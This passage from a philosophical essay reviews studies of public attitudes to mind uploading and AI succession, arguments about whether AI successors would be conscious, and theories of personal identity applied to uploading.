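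A larger study of the same stories would still leave the main question open, because none of the changes between versions added or removed the risks that matter here. Laakasuo and colleagues say they ruled out the scientist's death as an explanation for the condemnation. But his brain activity stopped in every version of Study 2, and the versions differed only in what happened to his heart. Someone who thinks a person dies when their brain stops would see a death in both versions, and someone who thinks a person survives in a good enough simulation would see no death in either, so both have good reason to ignore the heart.

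The description of the scientist's feelings had a similar weakness. It was meant to remind readers that he was still alive, but readers in the other group also learned that he had woken up inside the computer. Both groups therefore read about an upload that had experiences, though one version of the story described them at greater length. The experiment did not include an upload that behaved like the scientist but felt nothing.

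The destinations in Study 1 carried different kinds of risk. A chimpanzee's brain almost certainly supports experience, and it is less clear that a computer can. But a chimpanzee's brain is much smaller than a human's and may have no room for a human mind, and it already belongs to a chimpanzee. Readers worried about consciousness might therefore prefer the chimpanzee, while those worried about losing the scientist might prefer the computer. If both kinds of reader took part, their reactions could cancel out in the averages.

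### Did readers think the scientist had died?

Laakasuo and colleagues also had indirect evidence on whether readers saw the upload as a death. In Study 2, people who were more anxious about dying approved of the upload slightly more. The researchers report that people who condemn suicide also approved more, and they conclude that readers saw uploading as a way to extend life.

The finding about suicide is unreliable. According to the paper, a high score on the suicide scale meant approval of suicide, since participants rated statements such as "People should have the right to take their own lives". If that description is correct, the people who approved of uploading were those who accept suicide, which is the opposite of the published finding. Participants might then have seen a resemblance between the two acts, or tolerant people might have accepted both. Either way, the association was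 no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for participants' general moral attitudes.

The result for death anxiety is clearer but weak, and it also lost significance when the researchers added measures of disgust. It may reflect hope more than belief, because someone who dreads dying has a strong motive to think that uploads survive. The wish to escape death could therefore distort people's judgement of uploading, just as revulsion could.

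In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a second paper about the 1,007 people in the 2021 study, Laakasuo, Sundvall, Francis and colleagues (2023) compared approval by belief in an afterlife. Approval averaged 4.6 out of 7 among people who expected no afterlife, 4.2 among those who were unsure and 3.9 among those who believed in one. These averages are all fairly close to the midpoint. They are also more favourable than *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018) would suggest. That University of Helsinki press release describes the Finnish participants in Study 1 as generally disapproving.

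Some believers may have thought that a soul cannot move into a computer, and others that only God should decide when a life ends. People can state both reasons, so to the extent that such beliefs explain the lower approval, the condemnation gives us no information beyond the reasons themselves.

### Purity and sexual disgust

In all four of the 2018 studies, people who cared more about moral purity condemned uploading more. The researchers measured this concern with a standard questionnaire, which includes a question about how important a virtue chastity is. In Studies 2 and 3, participants also rated how disgusting they would find various experiences. People more disgusted by sexual experiences, such as hearing two strangers have sex, were more likely to condemn the upload, but people more disgusted by sources of disease, such as stepping in dog faeces, were not.

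The associations were modest. Among the Finnish students, one extra point of sexual disgust on the seven-point scale went with 0.17 points less approval. Sexual disgust, purity and interest in science fiction together accounted for about 9% of the variation in approval. In the larger 2021 sample, approval correlated at −0.32 with sexual disgust and only −0.08 with disgust at disease.

The weak result for disease is evidence against the idea that the revulsion comes from an inherited defence against infection. If it did, people who find mould and open sores most disgusting should have condemned uploading most, but they hardly differed from anyone else. Henry's story has very little gore, though, so readers might react differently to a procedure in which technicians slice a preserved brain.

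In the press release, Laakasuo suggested why sexual disgust might matter. Nobody could have biological children with a person who had digitised his brain, and digital copies could multiply by dividing, like amoebas, which would make sex obsolete. If this were right, people who could not explain their revulsion would be responding to a real feature of uploading, the end of biological reproduction, which might matter a great deal for the future of human life.

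But the story does not mention children, partners or copies of Henry, so readers would have had to infer or sense the consequences for reproduction themselves. It is also unclear why people who are easily disgusted by sex should be the ones to object to its disappearance. An evolutionary psychologist could answer that sexual disgust exists to steer people away from partners with whom they could not raise healthy children, and that an upload is such a partner. But nobody in the story is looking for a partner, and people don't usually think it immoral for a man to become infertile. If Laakasuo's suggestion is right, readers should condemn the upload of a young man who wants children more than that of an elderly widower. These studies did not test that.

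Laakasuo and colleagues give a different explanation in the paper itself. Some items on the sexual disgust scale describe being treated as an object, such as learning that someone you dislike has sexual fantasies about you. People who score high may object to treating a mind as a thing that someone can copy, move and store. This explanation fits the story better, because Henry handles his own mind like a file, but it is also untested.

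People who score high on sexual disgust might also favour strict limits on what people do with their bodies. When Laakasuo and colleagues added political orientation to their model in 2021, sexual disgust still predicted lower approval of uploading, so political conservatism does not fully explain the pattern. But someone can hold strict views about the body without being conservative in other ways.

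A correlation of this kind shows who condemns uploading, but not what they are responding to or whether they are mistaken. People with a keen sense of smell complain more about perfume, and they are also the first to notice a gas leak. Similarly, people who are easily disgusted might react more strongly to both harmless and harmful practices. The 2018 paper mentions Kass's appeal to repugnance and describes its results as "confirming the existing prejudices" and tracing them to sexual disgust and purity norms. Calling the reaction a prejudice requires evidence that it occurs just as often when a practice is harmless, and the researchers did not collect any.

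The same caution applies to unflattering facts about people who approve. The 2021 study found that people with Machiavellian attitudes, who see others as tools and like to manipulate them, approved of the upload more. They may just mind less that Henry ignores the permit rules to get his way, so the finding doesn't show that the people who condemn the upload are more decent and therefore better guides. The result was also exploratory, since the researchers had predicted an effect of psychopathy and turned to Machiavellianism when that effect proved weak.

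### Science fiction and familiarity

In all four of the 2018 studies, people who were more interested in science fiction tended to approve more of mind uploading. In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans and similarly found that those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading.

This counts against the theory that people learn their dread from films. If frightening stories were the main source of the revulsion, the people who had seen the most of them should feel it most. A weaker form of the theory could still be true, because someone who has seen only *The Terminator* might be more frightened than a fan who has also seen stories about friendly robots and happy uploads. Alternatively, people who already like the idea of uploading may choose to watch science fiction.

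If exposure does make people more accepting, their original reaction was probably partly wariness of something strange, and Caplan gives such wariness as a reason to discount repugnance. The fans would not necessarily be better judges of uploading, since fiction can make it familiar whether or not it is safe.

### What people fear about their own upload

Condemning someone else for uploading is different from not wanting to be uploaded yourself. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* illustrates the difference with glasses, which most people don't need but hardly anyone condemns others for wearing. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine being uploaded themselves. Thornton built a website that told the stories of two uploaded men through clips from the comedy series *Upload* and the horror game *Soma*. The 128 participants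 spent about 71 minutes on it, answering questions along the way.

They ranked their three greatest concerns from a list Thornton had prepared. A first choice earned three points, a second choice two and a third choice one. Mental abuse or torture came first with 95 points, and the fear that life would lose its meaning came second with 71. Being "just a copy or clone" tied with hacking and loss of privacy at 66.

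No single concern dominated, as mental abuse received only about 13% of the 717 points. Participants agreed more about the benefits, giving 22% of the 750 points to being there for loved ones after death.

People who fear that an upload would be tortured, the leading concern, must assume that it would be conscious. Most also seem to fear this for themselves, which suggests that they expected to be the one who suffered, though they could have been afraid for a copy. We can't conclude that few people doubt whether uploads would have experiences, because the list did not include that doubt. It did include the effect on humanity as a species, which received only 32 points, but people imagining their own afterlife may not be thinking about the species.

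Most participants had noticeable concerns that an upload would be "not truly you", and only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. Only a minority said they would see their new existence as a direct continuation of their previous self. One participant completed the sentence "If I was an upload, I would feel" with "Incomplete, I would not feel like myself." Even with these doubts, most thought that the new existence would be worth living, and 38% said they would upload if their body were dying.

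Participants gave these answers after watching the clips, and no control group answered without watching them. Just before the question about surviving as a copy, they saw the hero of *Soma* left behind as a copy while another version of him goes into space, and heard him say that the copies are "not us". People who had never considered the problem of copying were probably thinking about it by then. Thornton acknowledges that the clips may have influenced the answers.

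The study is better evidence about worries than about revulsion. Thornton and colleagues report that some participants found uploading repugnant in any context, and they connect this with religious and spiritual beliefs. But in most of their answers, participants chose or described specific harms and losses. The risks of abuse and hacking depend on who controls the computer, and strong legal protection and secure hardware would reduce them. Those measures would not help someone who thinks that the upload would not be them.

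### Being replaced by AI

Surveys about AI rarely separate replacement from the other things people dislike about it. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) comes closer than most to doing so. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI. The highest-rated reasons concerned human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The institute summarises these as "replacement" and "extinction".

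So people regard replacement as a good reason not to build advanced AI when a survey offers it to them. The survey does not show whether they feel revulsion at being replaced. It also mixes replacement with harms that most people would oppose whatever their views, such as the death of everyone alive.

Answers to another question in the same survey do not reliably separate the two. For AI at the level of human experts, 17% of respondents said nobody should ever develop it, while 40% wanted development halted until it was proven safe and controllable. The 40% may be mainly afraid of harm, since someone who objects to replacement as such should be harder to satisfy with a proof of safety. But an AI system that people can control has not replaced them as the holders of power, so a respondent who found succession repugnant could have chosen either answer.

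*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed the arguments people themselves made about AI risk. It found six speakers who argued that AI would make humans obsolete and become a successor species, and only two who argued that the loss of every conscious mind would be a moral disaster. These numbers are too small to support strong conclusions about the public, but they do show that some people can put the idea of replacement into words without claiming that the successors would feel nothing.

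One survey result seems to go against the idea that people dread unconscious successors. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 59% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. But people who see conscious AI as a more dangerous rival might still think a world containing only unconscious AI would be worse. Experiments that vary whether an AI is sentient test this more directly.

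Much of the evidence about public attitudes concerns more immediate issues than AI succession. TechSpot's *Pew survey* (2026) reported that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021, and that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. People can be very worried about work without having any view on whether AI should succeed humans. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, found that the public expects AI to do more harm than good to people's independence, sense of purpose and trust in shared values over the coming decade. This is closer to the worry that human values would slowly disappear, but it is a prediction about society that people can state openly.

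People can also expect AI to cause a disaster without seeming to feel much about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters by the magazine *The Argument*. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some who left it out may have felt that politicians could do nothing about it. Even so, the poll shows that a researcher cannot infer strong feelings from a high estimate of the danger, or vice versa.

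*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports something similar about extinction in general, based on five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants considered extinction one of several important problems. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing it should become society's highest priority.

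What people find bad about extinction depends partly on what a question brings to mind. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes experiments that Schubert ran with Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber. Participants compared a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everybody. A large majority thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than the step from 80% dead to everybody dead. Significantly more people judged the second step to be worse when the researchers reminded them that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from the larger one. A clear majority did so when the researchers also told them that the future would be extraordinarily long and good if humanity survived.

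Schubert thinks people first consider immediate harm, here the number of deaths. The peaceful succession described at the start, in which people have fewer children and the last of them dies of old age, involves no such harm. If people mainly object to deaths, they should find that story much less disturbing than one in which AI systems kill everyone. If they recoil from the peaceful story almost as strongly, they must be responding to something else, such as the loss of human control or the absence of human beings. Researchers cannot distinguish these reactions with a survey that asks only about "extinction", because respondents may be picturing a massacre.

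## Checking the worry that successors would not be conscious

The story of peaceful succession leaves out whether anything in the AI civilisation has experiences. The machines might delight in their discoveries, or they might make them without feeling anything, as a pocket calculator adds. A reader who recoils from the story may have tacitly assumed that the machines feel nothing.

Something is conscious, in this sense, if it has experiences of any kind. A dog in pain is conscious, but a smoke alarm presumably isn't.

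### A Disneyland without children

The best-known image of an unconscious civilisation is the "Disneyland without children" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagined digital workers in a fiercely competitive economy who hand more and more of their tasks to specialised programs, until nobody conscious remains. The economy would go on producing technological marvels with no one to benefit.

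The argument behind the image has two premises:

- Much or all of what makes a world good depends on someone experiencing it.
- A system could be capable enough to take humanity's place without experiencing anything.

If both are true, a machine civilisation could flourish by every outward measure and still be worth little or nothing.

This conclusion is only about what could happen. To turn it into an estimate of risk, let *s* be the share of a good civilisation's value that depends on experience, and let *q* be the probability that the successors have none. Compared with a conscious civilisation that is otherwise the same,

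expected share of value lost = *q* × *s*.

Someone who sets *s* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.5 should expect succession to lose 45% of the value. The formula assumes that the conscious civilisation's experiences would be good on balance, which they might not be.

### Whether value needs someone to experience it

Hedonists accept the premise about value because they think that only pleasant experiences make a life go well. Most other people need an argument for it. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a philosophical commentary, offers one in reply to Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who proposed preparing AI successors in case a pandemic or runaway climate change ended the human species. Lavazza and Vilaça acknowledged that these successors might not be conscious.

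The commentary begins with the strongest argument for unconscious successors. Many philosophers believe that knowledge, skill, virtue, friendship and getting what one wants are good in themselves, apart from how they feel. If a machine could know and want things without feeling anything, it could have these goods too.

Suppose someone offers you many extra years of life, but you would spend them like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything you do. You might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge, play the piano superbly, or even finish your novel, though neither you nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. The commentary predicts that few people would accept, and that seems right. Even goods that aren't experiences, such as knowledge or a finished novel, apparently lose most of their appeal when all experience is gone.

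But the sleepwalker case concerns what people want for themselves, and a person could insist on being awake for their own life without thinking that an unobserved world is worthless. The commentary therefore adds a second case in which nobody's own life is at stake. It describes a world full of systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, each making great advances in some branch of science or culture, with no conscious observer anywhere. Many readers will see little value in such a world. The commentary offers no further argument to those who do see value in it, and the AI researcher who told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in AIs trained on human text may be one of them.

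In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore went further than most in this direction, arguing that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. But he also thought that the value of unseen beauty was negligible compared with the value of someone enjoying it. So even people who deny that all of a world's value depends on experience can accept that much of it does, which is enough to make *s* large.

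The neuroscientist Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, doubts the link between consciousness and moral concern for a different reason. He thinks people may come to accept that AI systems have the mental functions we associate with consciousness, yet deny that the systems matter morally. Moral status might instead depend on features of biological life, such as frailty and the constant need to stay alive. If so, making the successors conscious would not be enough to make their civilisation valuable. Fleming offers this as a possibility. It needs more work, because bacteria are also frail and must work to stay alive, yet hardly anyone minds killing them.

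### Whether successors could do without it

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander treats the loss of consciousness as one of the main things that could go wrong with a machine future. He writes that it would feel like a loss, "maybe a total loss", if consciousness vanished from the universe forever. We would be lucky, in his view, if consciousness were a basic feature of information processing, because anything clever enough to outcompete humans would then be at least as conscious as they are. But it may belong to only a tiny subset of the useful ways to process information. Alexander points to Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, in which astronauts meet aliens that are highly intelligent but have no experiences.

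Torres described technologists who hope to merge humans with machines, which might seem to guarantee that experience continues. Alexander doubts that such a merger will happen by default. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but today the human adds nothing. Alexander expects the same in other fields, perhaps before anyone can merge with an AI. Competition would then favour whatever performed best, whether or not it was conscious.

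Whether the best performers would be conscious depends largely on what consciousness is. Computational functionalists think it consists in processing information in the right way, so any machine doing the same processing as a brain would have the same experiences. They can point out that research on people has connected consciousness with functions a computer might perform. For example, experimenters flash a word so briefly that participants deny having seen it, and compare this with a word that participants do see. The seen word becomes available for speech, memory and planning all at once. Fleming lists this "global availability" among the functions connected with consciousness, along with monitoring one's own thoughts and acting as an agent.

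On biological views, consciousness depends on something about living bodies that a program lacks. Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that it depends on our nature as living organisms. He adds in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that people assume intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in humans.

The philosopher John Searle defended the biological side by arguing that a computer simulation of a hurricane makes nothing wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of a brain to produce a mind. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) replies that a program simulating a calculator really does add 2 and 2, because addition only requires getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by the right steps. A simulated mind is a real mind if consciousness is like addition, but only a description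 of one if consciousness is like a hurricane. Searle's comparison assumes that consciousness is like a hurricane, which is the point in dispute, and the calculator example doesn't prove that it is like addition.

On the biological view, it is therefore almost certain that a highly capable digital computer could lack experience. This is much less certain on the functionalist view. Chandaria and colleagues note that consciousness and intelligence can in principle exist without each other, but that the features several theories treat as signs of consciousness overlap closely with those a system needs for general intelligence. A civilisation of AI scientists would probably have to share information widely among its parts and monitor its own reasoning. If functionalists are right about which functions matter, it might become conscious even if nobody tried to make it so.

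### Expert assessments in 2025 and 2026

Experts disagree about whether AI systems are or could become conscious. *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (Berg, 2025) argues that a growing body of evidence has made it untenable to dismiss the possibility that leading AI systems are conscious. *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026), published in *Nature*, argues that intelligence alone is not enough for experience. Fleming quotes its conclusion that silicon-based AI is "unlikely to be or become conscious" however intelligent it gets, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not conscious. *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (Sandle, 2026) reports that Thomas Nagel, the philosopher who made "what it is like" the standard way of describing consciousness, dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots.

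Seth, Block and Tononi all doubt that silicon chips would be conscious, but they start from different theories. Seth emphasises the living organism, and the philosopher Ned Block defends the hypothesis that consciousness requires "meat". According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, whatever program it runs. They can't all be right about what consciousness is, but their shared conclusion is more robust than any one of the theories. It could still be wrong if functionalism is true.

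Fleming objects to how the *Nature* article separates consciousness from intelligence. The article defines intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that any ability a psychologist could measure in an AI counts as intelligence and never as a sign of consciousness. Fleming says this settles the question by argument, before anyone has run an experiment. He and the philosopher Nick Shea think researchers must test empirically whether the functions that matter in humans require biological detail. If they do, he adds, engineers might one day reproduce that detail in a machine. His criticism is good, but it addresses only one of the article's three lines of argument. The objections to functionalism and the theories that tie consciousness to particular materials would remain.

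Functionalism is also less widely accepted than its popularity among computer scientists might suggest. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* estimates that at most a third of philosophers accept or lean towards the computational version. AI researchers are more optimistic about conscious machines. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 of them, in which 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% by 2100.

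Chandaria and colleagues, most of them from Google DeepMind and British universities, tried to show where such disagreements come from. They sort theories by the level of description that each treats as decisive, from outward behaviour through computation and physical causal structure to the organism and its dealings with its environment. A user of their model says how likely each level is to be the decisive one, and how likely a given AI system is to have what that level requires. The model then takes a weighted average:

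*P*(conscious) = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₅*p*₅,

where each *w* is the probability that a level is decisive and each *p* is the probability that the system qualifies at that level.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, Ann and Ben agree that a system has a 60% chance of being conscious if consciousness depends on computation, and a 1% chance if it depends on being an organism. Ann is 90% confident that it depends on computation, so her estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 54%. Ben is 90% confident that it depends on being an organism, so his estimate is about 7%. Their estimates differ almost eightfold even though they interpret the evidence about the machine in the same way.

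With different assumptions, Chandaria and colleagues got probabilities of consciousness for current language models ranging from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They warn that these figures illustrate how much the assumptions matter and are not a measured range. If future successors merited the highest figure, *q* would be 0.2, and with *s* at 0.9 the expected loss would be 18% of the value of the future. With the lowest figure, the loss would be about 89%.

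So the worry is worth taking seriously on any of the main views, and the people most confident that machines can't be conscious have the most reason to fear being succeeded by them. But the estimates concern the language models of 2026 or silicon computers in general, and a succession that takes a century could end with very different machines. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing, so some of the risk would depend on what people chose to build.

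### Whether consciousness would be enough

Martin Rees, the British cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, would welcome machine successors only if they were conscious. Faggella interviewed him for a series on worthy successors and summarised his position in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that design their own successors. On this view, the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse and powerful future, rather than losing our species.

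If Rees is right, the "Disneyland without children" argument is the only serious objection to succession, and proof that the successors are conscious would remove it. Alexander gives a reason to doubt this. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, he imagines a fleet of advanced aliens coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are individuals with hopes and dreams, and are presumably conscious. Alexander bets that even Larry Page, who accused Musk of speciesism, would want humanity to fight back. He also argues that it would not have been racist for a Native American to want to stop English colonists from wiping out Native Americans. People have rights to life, liberty and property, and they keep those rights even if their attacker is more advanced or equally conscious.

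Rees could answer that stepping aside is different from being killed. The alien case shows that people may resist a violent replacement, but not that the civilisation left afterwards would be bad, and it has little bearing on a succession in which humans hand over power willingly. Alexander partly agrees, since he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not want to replace us by force.

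Even a peaceful, conscious successor might not be good. Alexander also wants successors to be distinct individuals and to care about art, philosophy and curiosity for their own sake. A ruthlessly optimised AI would study physics because physics is useful, but might have no use for music.

The blogger The Good Determinist (2026), in *Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot*, adds the simplest objection, that the value of consciousness depends on what the conscious being experiences. A trillion machines in agony would be worse than a trillion that felt nothing, so the earlier formula would give the wrong sign for a civilisation of suffering machines. Chandaria and colleagues take the danger of mass suffering seriously because people could copy conscious AI systems in huge numbers and run them at high speed.

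Consciousness is close to a requirement for a good successor, but it doesn't guarantee one. Someone convinced that the machines were conscious could still reasonably worry about cruelty, coercion or suffering.

### Whether the feeling could be about this

The signal hypothesis holds only if some people can sense the danger of unconscious successors without being able to state it, and it is not obvious what they would be sensing. Nobody can directly observe whether a machine has experiences, so people judge by its behaviour. Chandaria and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, note that humans readily see a mind in anything that seems to act with a purpose.

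Fluent speech is an especially strong cue that leads people to attribute minds to machines. Fleming agrees with Seth, Block and Tononi that people are tempted to see minds in language models in a way they are not with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If revulsion relied on such cues, it would be weaker towards charming, talkative successors that felt nothing than towards silent ones that might feel a great deal. Revulsion could therefore be a response to the idea of a civilisation without consciousness and still be a poor way to tell whether actual successors were conscious.

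Even so, if people recoil from succession because they assume the successors would not be conscious, their revulsion should weaken when they become convinced otherwise. Someone who mainly dreads the loss of human control would have no reason to feel better.

Public opinion appears at first to contradict the prediction. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults since 2021. In 2023, 69% of respondents supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, including pleasure and pain, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. If people mainly feared a future without conscious beings, it would be odd for them to want to ban the kind of AI that could prevent it.

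Support was similar in late 2024, when 66% of a nationally representative sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). The paper gives 58% for 2021 and 62% for 2023, so support seems to have risen slowly rather than fallen from 69%. Its 2023 figure differs from the 69%, probably because the survey collected data twice that year. The institute ran another wave of the survey in 2025.

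But people can want such a ban for the AI's sake. In the same 2021–2023 surveys, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. Someone who expects companies to overwork, copy and delete their machines has a good reason not to want machines that can suffer. That person could also think that if AI replaces humanity, it should be able to enjoy the universe it inherits.

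Others may support a ban because they feel threatened. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that people's perceptions of AI risk, and their trust in governments, companies and AI systems, predict their support for strict regulation, including bans on developing sentience. Besides, the ban question is about whether anyone should build sentient AI at all, not about choosing between a sentient successor and an unconscious one.

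In the 2024 survey's representative sample, 35% thought sentient AI was possible, 25% thought it was not, and 40% were unsure. If revulsion at succession comes from fear that the machines would not be conscious, it should be strongest among people who think sentient AI is impossible. The survey did not measure revulsion, but a future wave could do so at little cost.

### Separating sentience from autonomy

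Stories about AI usually give machines both feelings and independence, so it is hard to tell which bothers people. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 American participants. Everyone read about Corion, a fictional office assistant that does calculations and summarises information. When a cool breeze blew into the room, an autonomous Corion switched itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. A sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards. Other participants read that Corion couldn't do these things.

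Participants then rated statements about AI in general on a scale from 1 to 7. Three statements measured perceived harm, for example whether AI may harm future generations, and another three measured support for banning advanced kinds of AI.

Experiment 1 varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 varied only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 varied both independently, so some participants read about a Corion that could feel but could not act on its own. For these two experiments, the table's effects of autonomy on perceived harm are approximate values of *d*, converted from the published test statistics.

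| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher (*d* = 0.28) | Not varied | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Higher (*d* = 0.32) | Higher |
| 3 | 741 | Higher (*d* ≈ 0.24) | None detected | Lower |
| 4 | 1,451 | Higher (*d* ≈ 0.11) | None detected | None detected |

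Autonomy made people see AI as more harmful every time. Sentience did so only in Experiment 2, where participants learned nothing about Corion's autonomy. They apparently inferred it from sentience, because those who read about a sentient Corion also rated it far more autonomous. When participants also read whether Corion could act on its own, sentience no longer added to the perceived threat. This suggests that people who find sentient AI frightening are partly frightened of its independence.

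The contrast between autonomy and sentience shouldn't be overstated, because all the effects on perceived harm were small. In Experiment 4, the largest experiment, the effect of autonomy only just reached statistical significance, and a barely significant result may differ very little from a nonsignificant one. The contrast is clearest in Experiment 3.

Sentience never made AI seem less harmful, which is the more important result for the prediction about successors. The only sign of reassurance was the lower support for bans in Experiment 3, and it did not reappear in Experiment 4, which had about twice as many participants. Sentience did make people more concerned that AI be treated fairly and respectfully. Participants had largely accepted what they read about Corion's feelings, so disbelief doesn't easily explain the lack of reassurance.

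Yet Corion gives someone who fears an unconscious civilisation no reason to be reassured. It is one assistant in an office, with a human boss who blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime. The worry about a Disneyland without children arises only when machines are all that is left. Humans still exist in Corion's world, so it contains plenty of experience whether or not Corion feels the breeze.

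Perceived harm is also different from repugnance. Corion's readers might have found a machine that can feel less threatening but more repellent, or the reverse, and the questions about harm and bans could not have shown this.

The effects may also differ in size among the general public. Pauketat and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. When Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis put the AIMS questions to Prolific users in 2024, 57% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of the representative sample, and the Prolific users saw less risk in AI generally. Random assignment still makes the comparisons within each experiment fair, but people who are warier of AI could react differently to a machine that feels.

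## Checking the worry that an uploaded person has died

Even if everyone agreed that computers could be conscious, someone might still refuse to upload because she expected the upload to be somebody else. She would see the procedure as her own death, followed by the creation of a person with her memories. This worry is easy to overlook in an ordinary scan-and-copy upload, because the scan destroys the brain and no one remains in the original body to object.

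### The woman in the next room

Imagine a clinic whose scanner leaves the brain unharmed. A woman with an incurable illness is scanned, and her upload starts running at once. It greets her husband by his nickname while she sits in the next room. An hour later, a technician brings the lethal injection she agreed to that morning, when she thought it would be awkward for there to be two of her. She has changed her mind, but the technician tells her not to worry because she is already safe on the computer.

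Few people would find this comforting. If the injection kills her at one o'clock, it would presumably also kill her at a minute past noon. It is then hard to see why destroying her brain at exactly noon, as an ordinary scan-and-copy upload does, would be different.

Philosophers judge the case differently depending on what they think makes someone the same person over time. Bodily theories hold that a person lasts as long as her living body does, or in some versions her brain. On these theories, the woman with the tea is the one who arrived that morning, and the injection kills her. They also imply that the upload was never her, so she would have died in an ordinary scan-and-copy upload too.

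On psychological theories, a person continues through a chain of memories, intentions and character traits, in which earlier mental states cause later ones. The upload and the woman in the next room both have such a chain leading back to the woman who arrived. They can't both be her, because then they would be the same person, and only one of them is tasting tea. If a psychological theorist adds that the chain must not branch, then a perfect scan would end the woman's existence at noon without touching her, which is hard to believe.

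Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to her. Between noon and one, the closest is the woman with the tea, who has the original brain as well as the memories. If the scan had destroyed her brain, the upload would have been the closest, and she would have survived as the upload. So whether the upload is her depends on whether someone in another room is still alive. By one o'clock the upload has already been someone else for an hour, so the view also gives her an odd reason to prefer dying during the scan.

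Derek Parfit thought all these theorists cared too much about identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds a replica on Mars. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) treats destructive uploading as a more plausible version of the same case. Parfit concluded that what matters is a relation he called R, roughly the psychological chain described above, whatever causes it and whether or not it branches.

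If Parfit is right, the woman had about as much reason that morning to look forward to the upload's life as to her own. When she is injected, she loses little more than the hour since the scan, which the upload will not remember. His view implies that failing to survive the injection is much less bad than she thinks, not that she survives it.

Parfit did not expect his feelings to change accordingly. He compared the fear he would have before the journey to the fear he felt at a window at the top of a skyscraper, where he knew he was in no danger. If he is right about what matters, the dread of uploading is like that fear of heights, a normally useful response to a danger that isn't there, but if he is wrong, the danger is real.

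In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker takes a position between these. A printed copy of a novel is a token, and the novel itself is a type, which survives as long as some copy does. Walker argues that uploading loses the token but saves the type, and that saving the type may justify losing the token. People can accept losing a printed copy when the novel survives because the copy, unlike the woman with the tea, has no wish to go on existing.

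### Chalmers's argument for each side

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) says he believes uploads could be conscious, but that this doesn't settle whether a person would survive being uploaded. He gives the example of a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience without being him, and sparing the twin would not make up for killing Chalmers.

His argument that a person would not survive a destructive upload starts from a non-destructive one. A man called Dave has his brain scanned without damage, so there is now a biological Dave and a digital one.

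1. If Dave's brain is still there, the digital copy is not Dave.
2. If the copy is not Dave when the brain is still there, it is not Dave when the brain is gone.
3. So in a destructive upload, the copy is not Dave.

The first premise fits what most people would say about Dave's house and friends, which seem to belong to the biological Dave. The second premise, which closest-continuer theorists have to reject, is plausible because destroying something in one room should not turn a copy in another room into the original.

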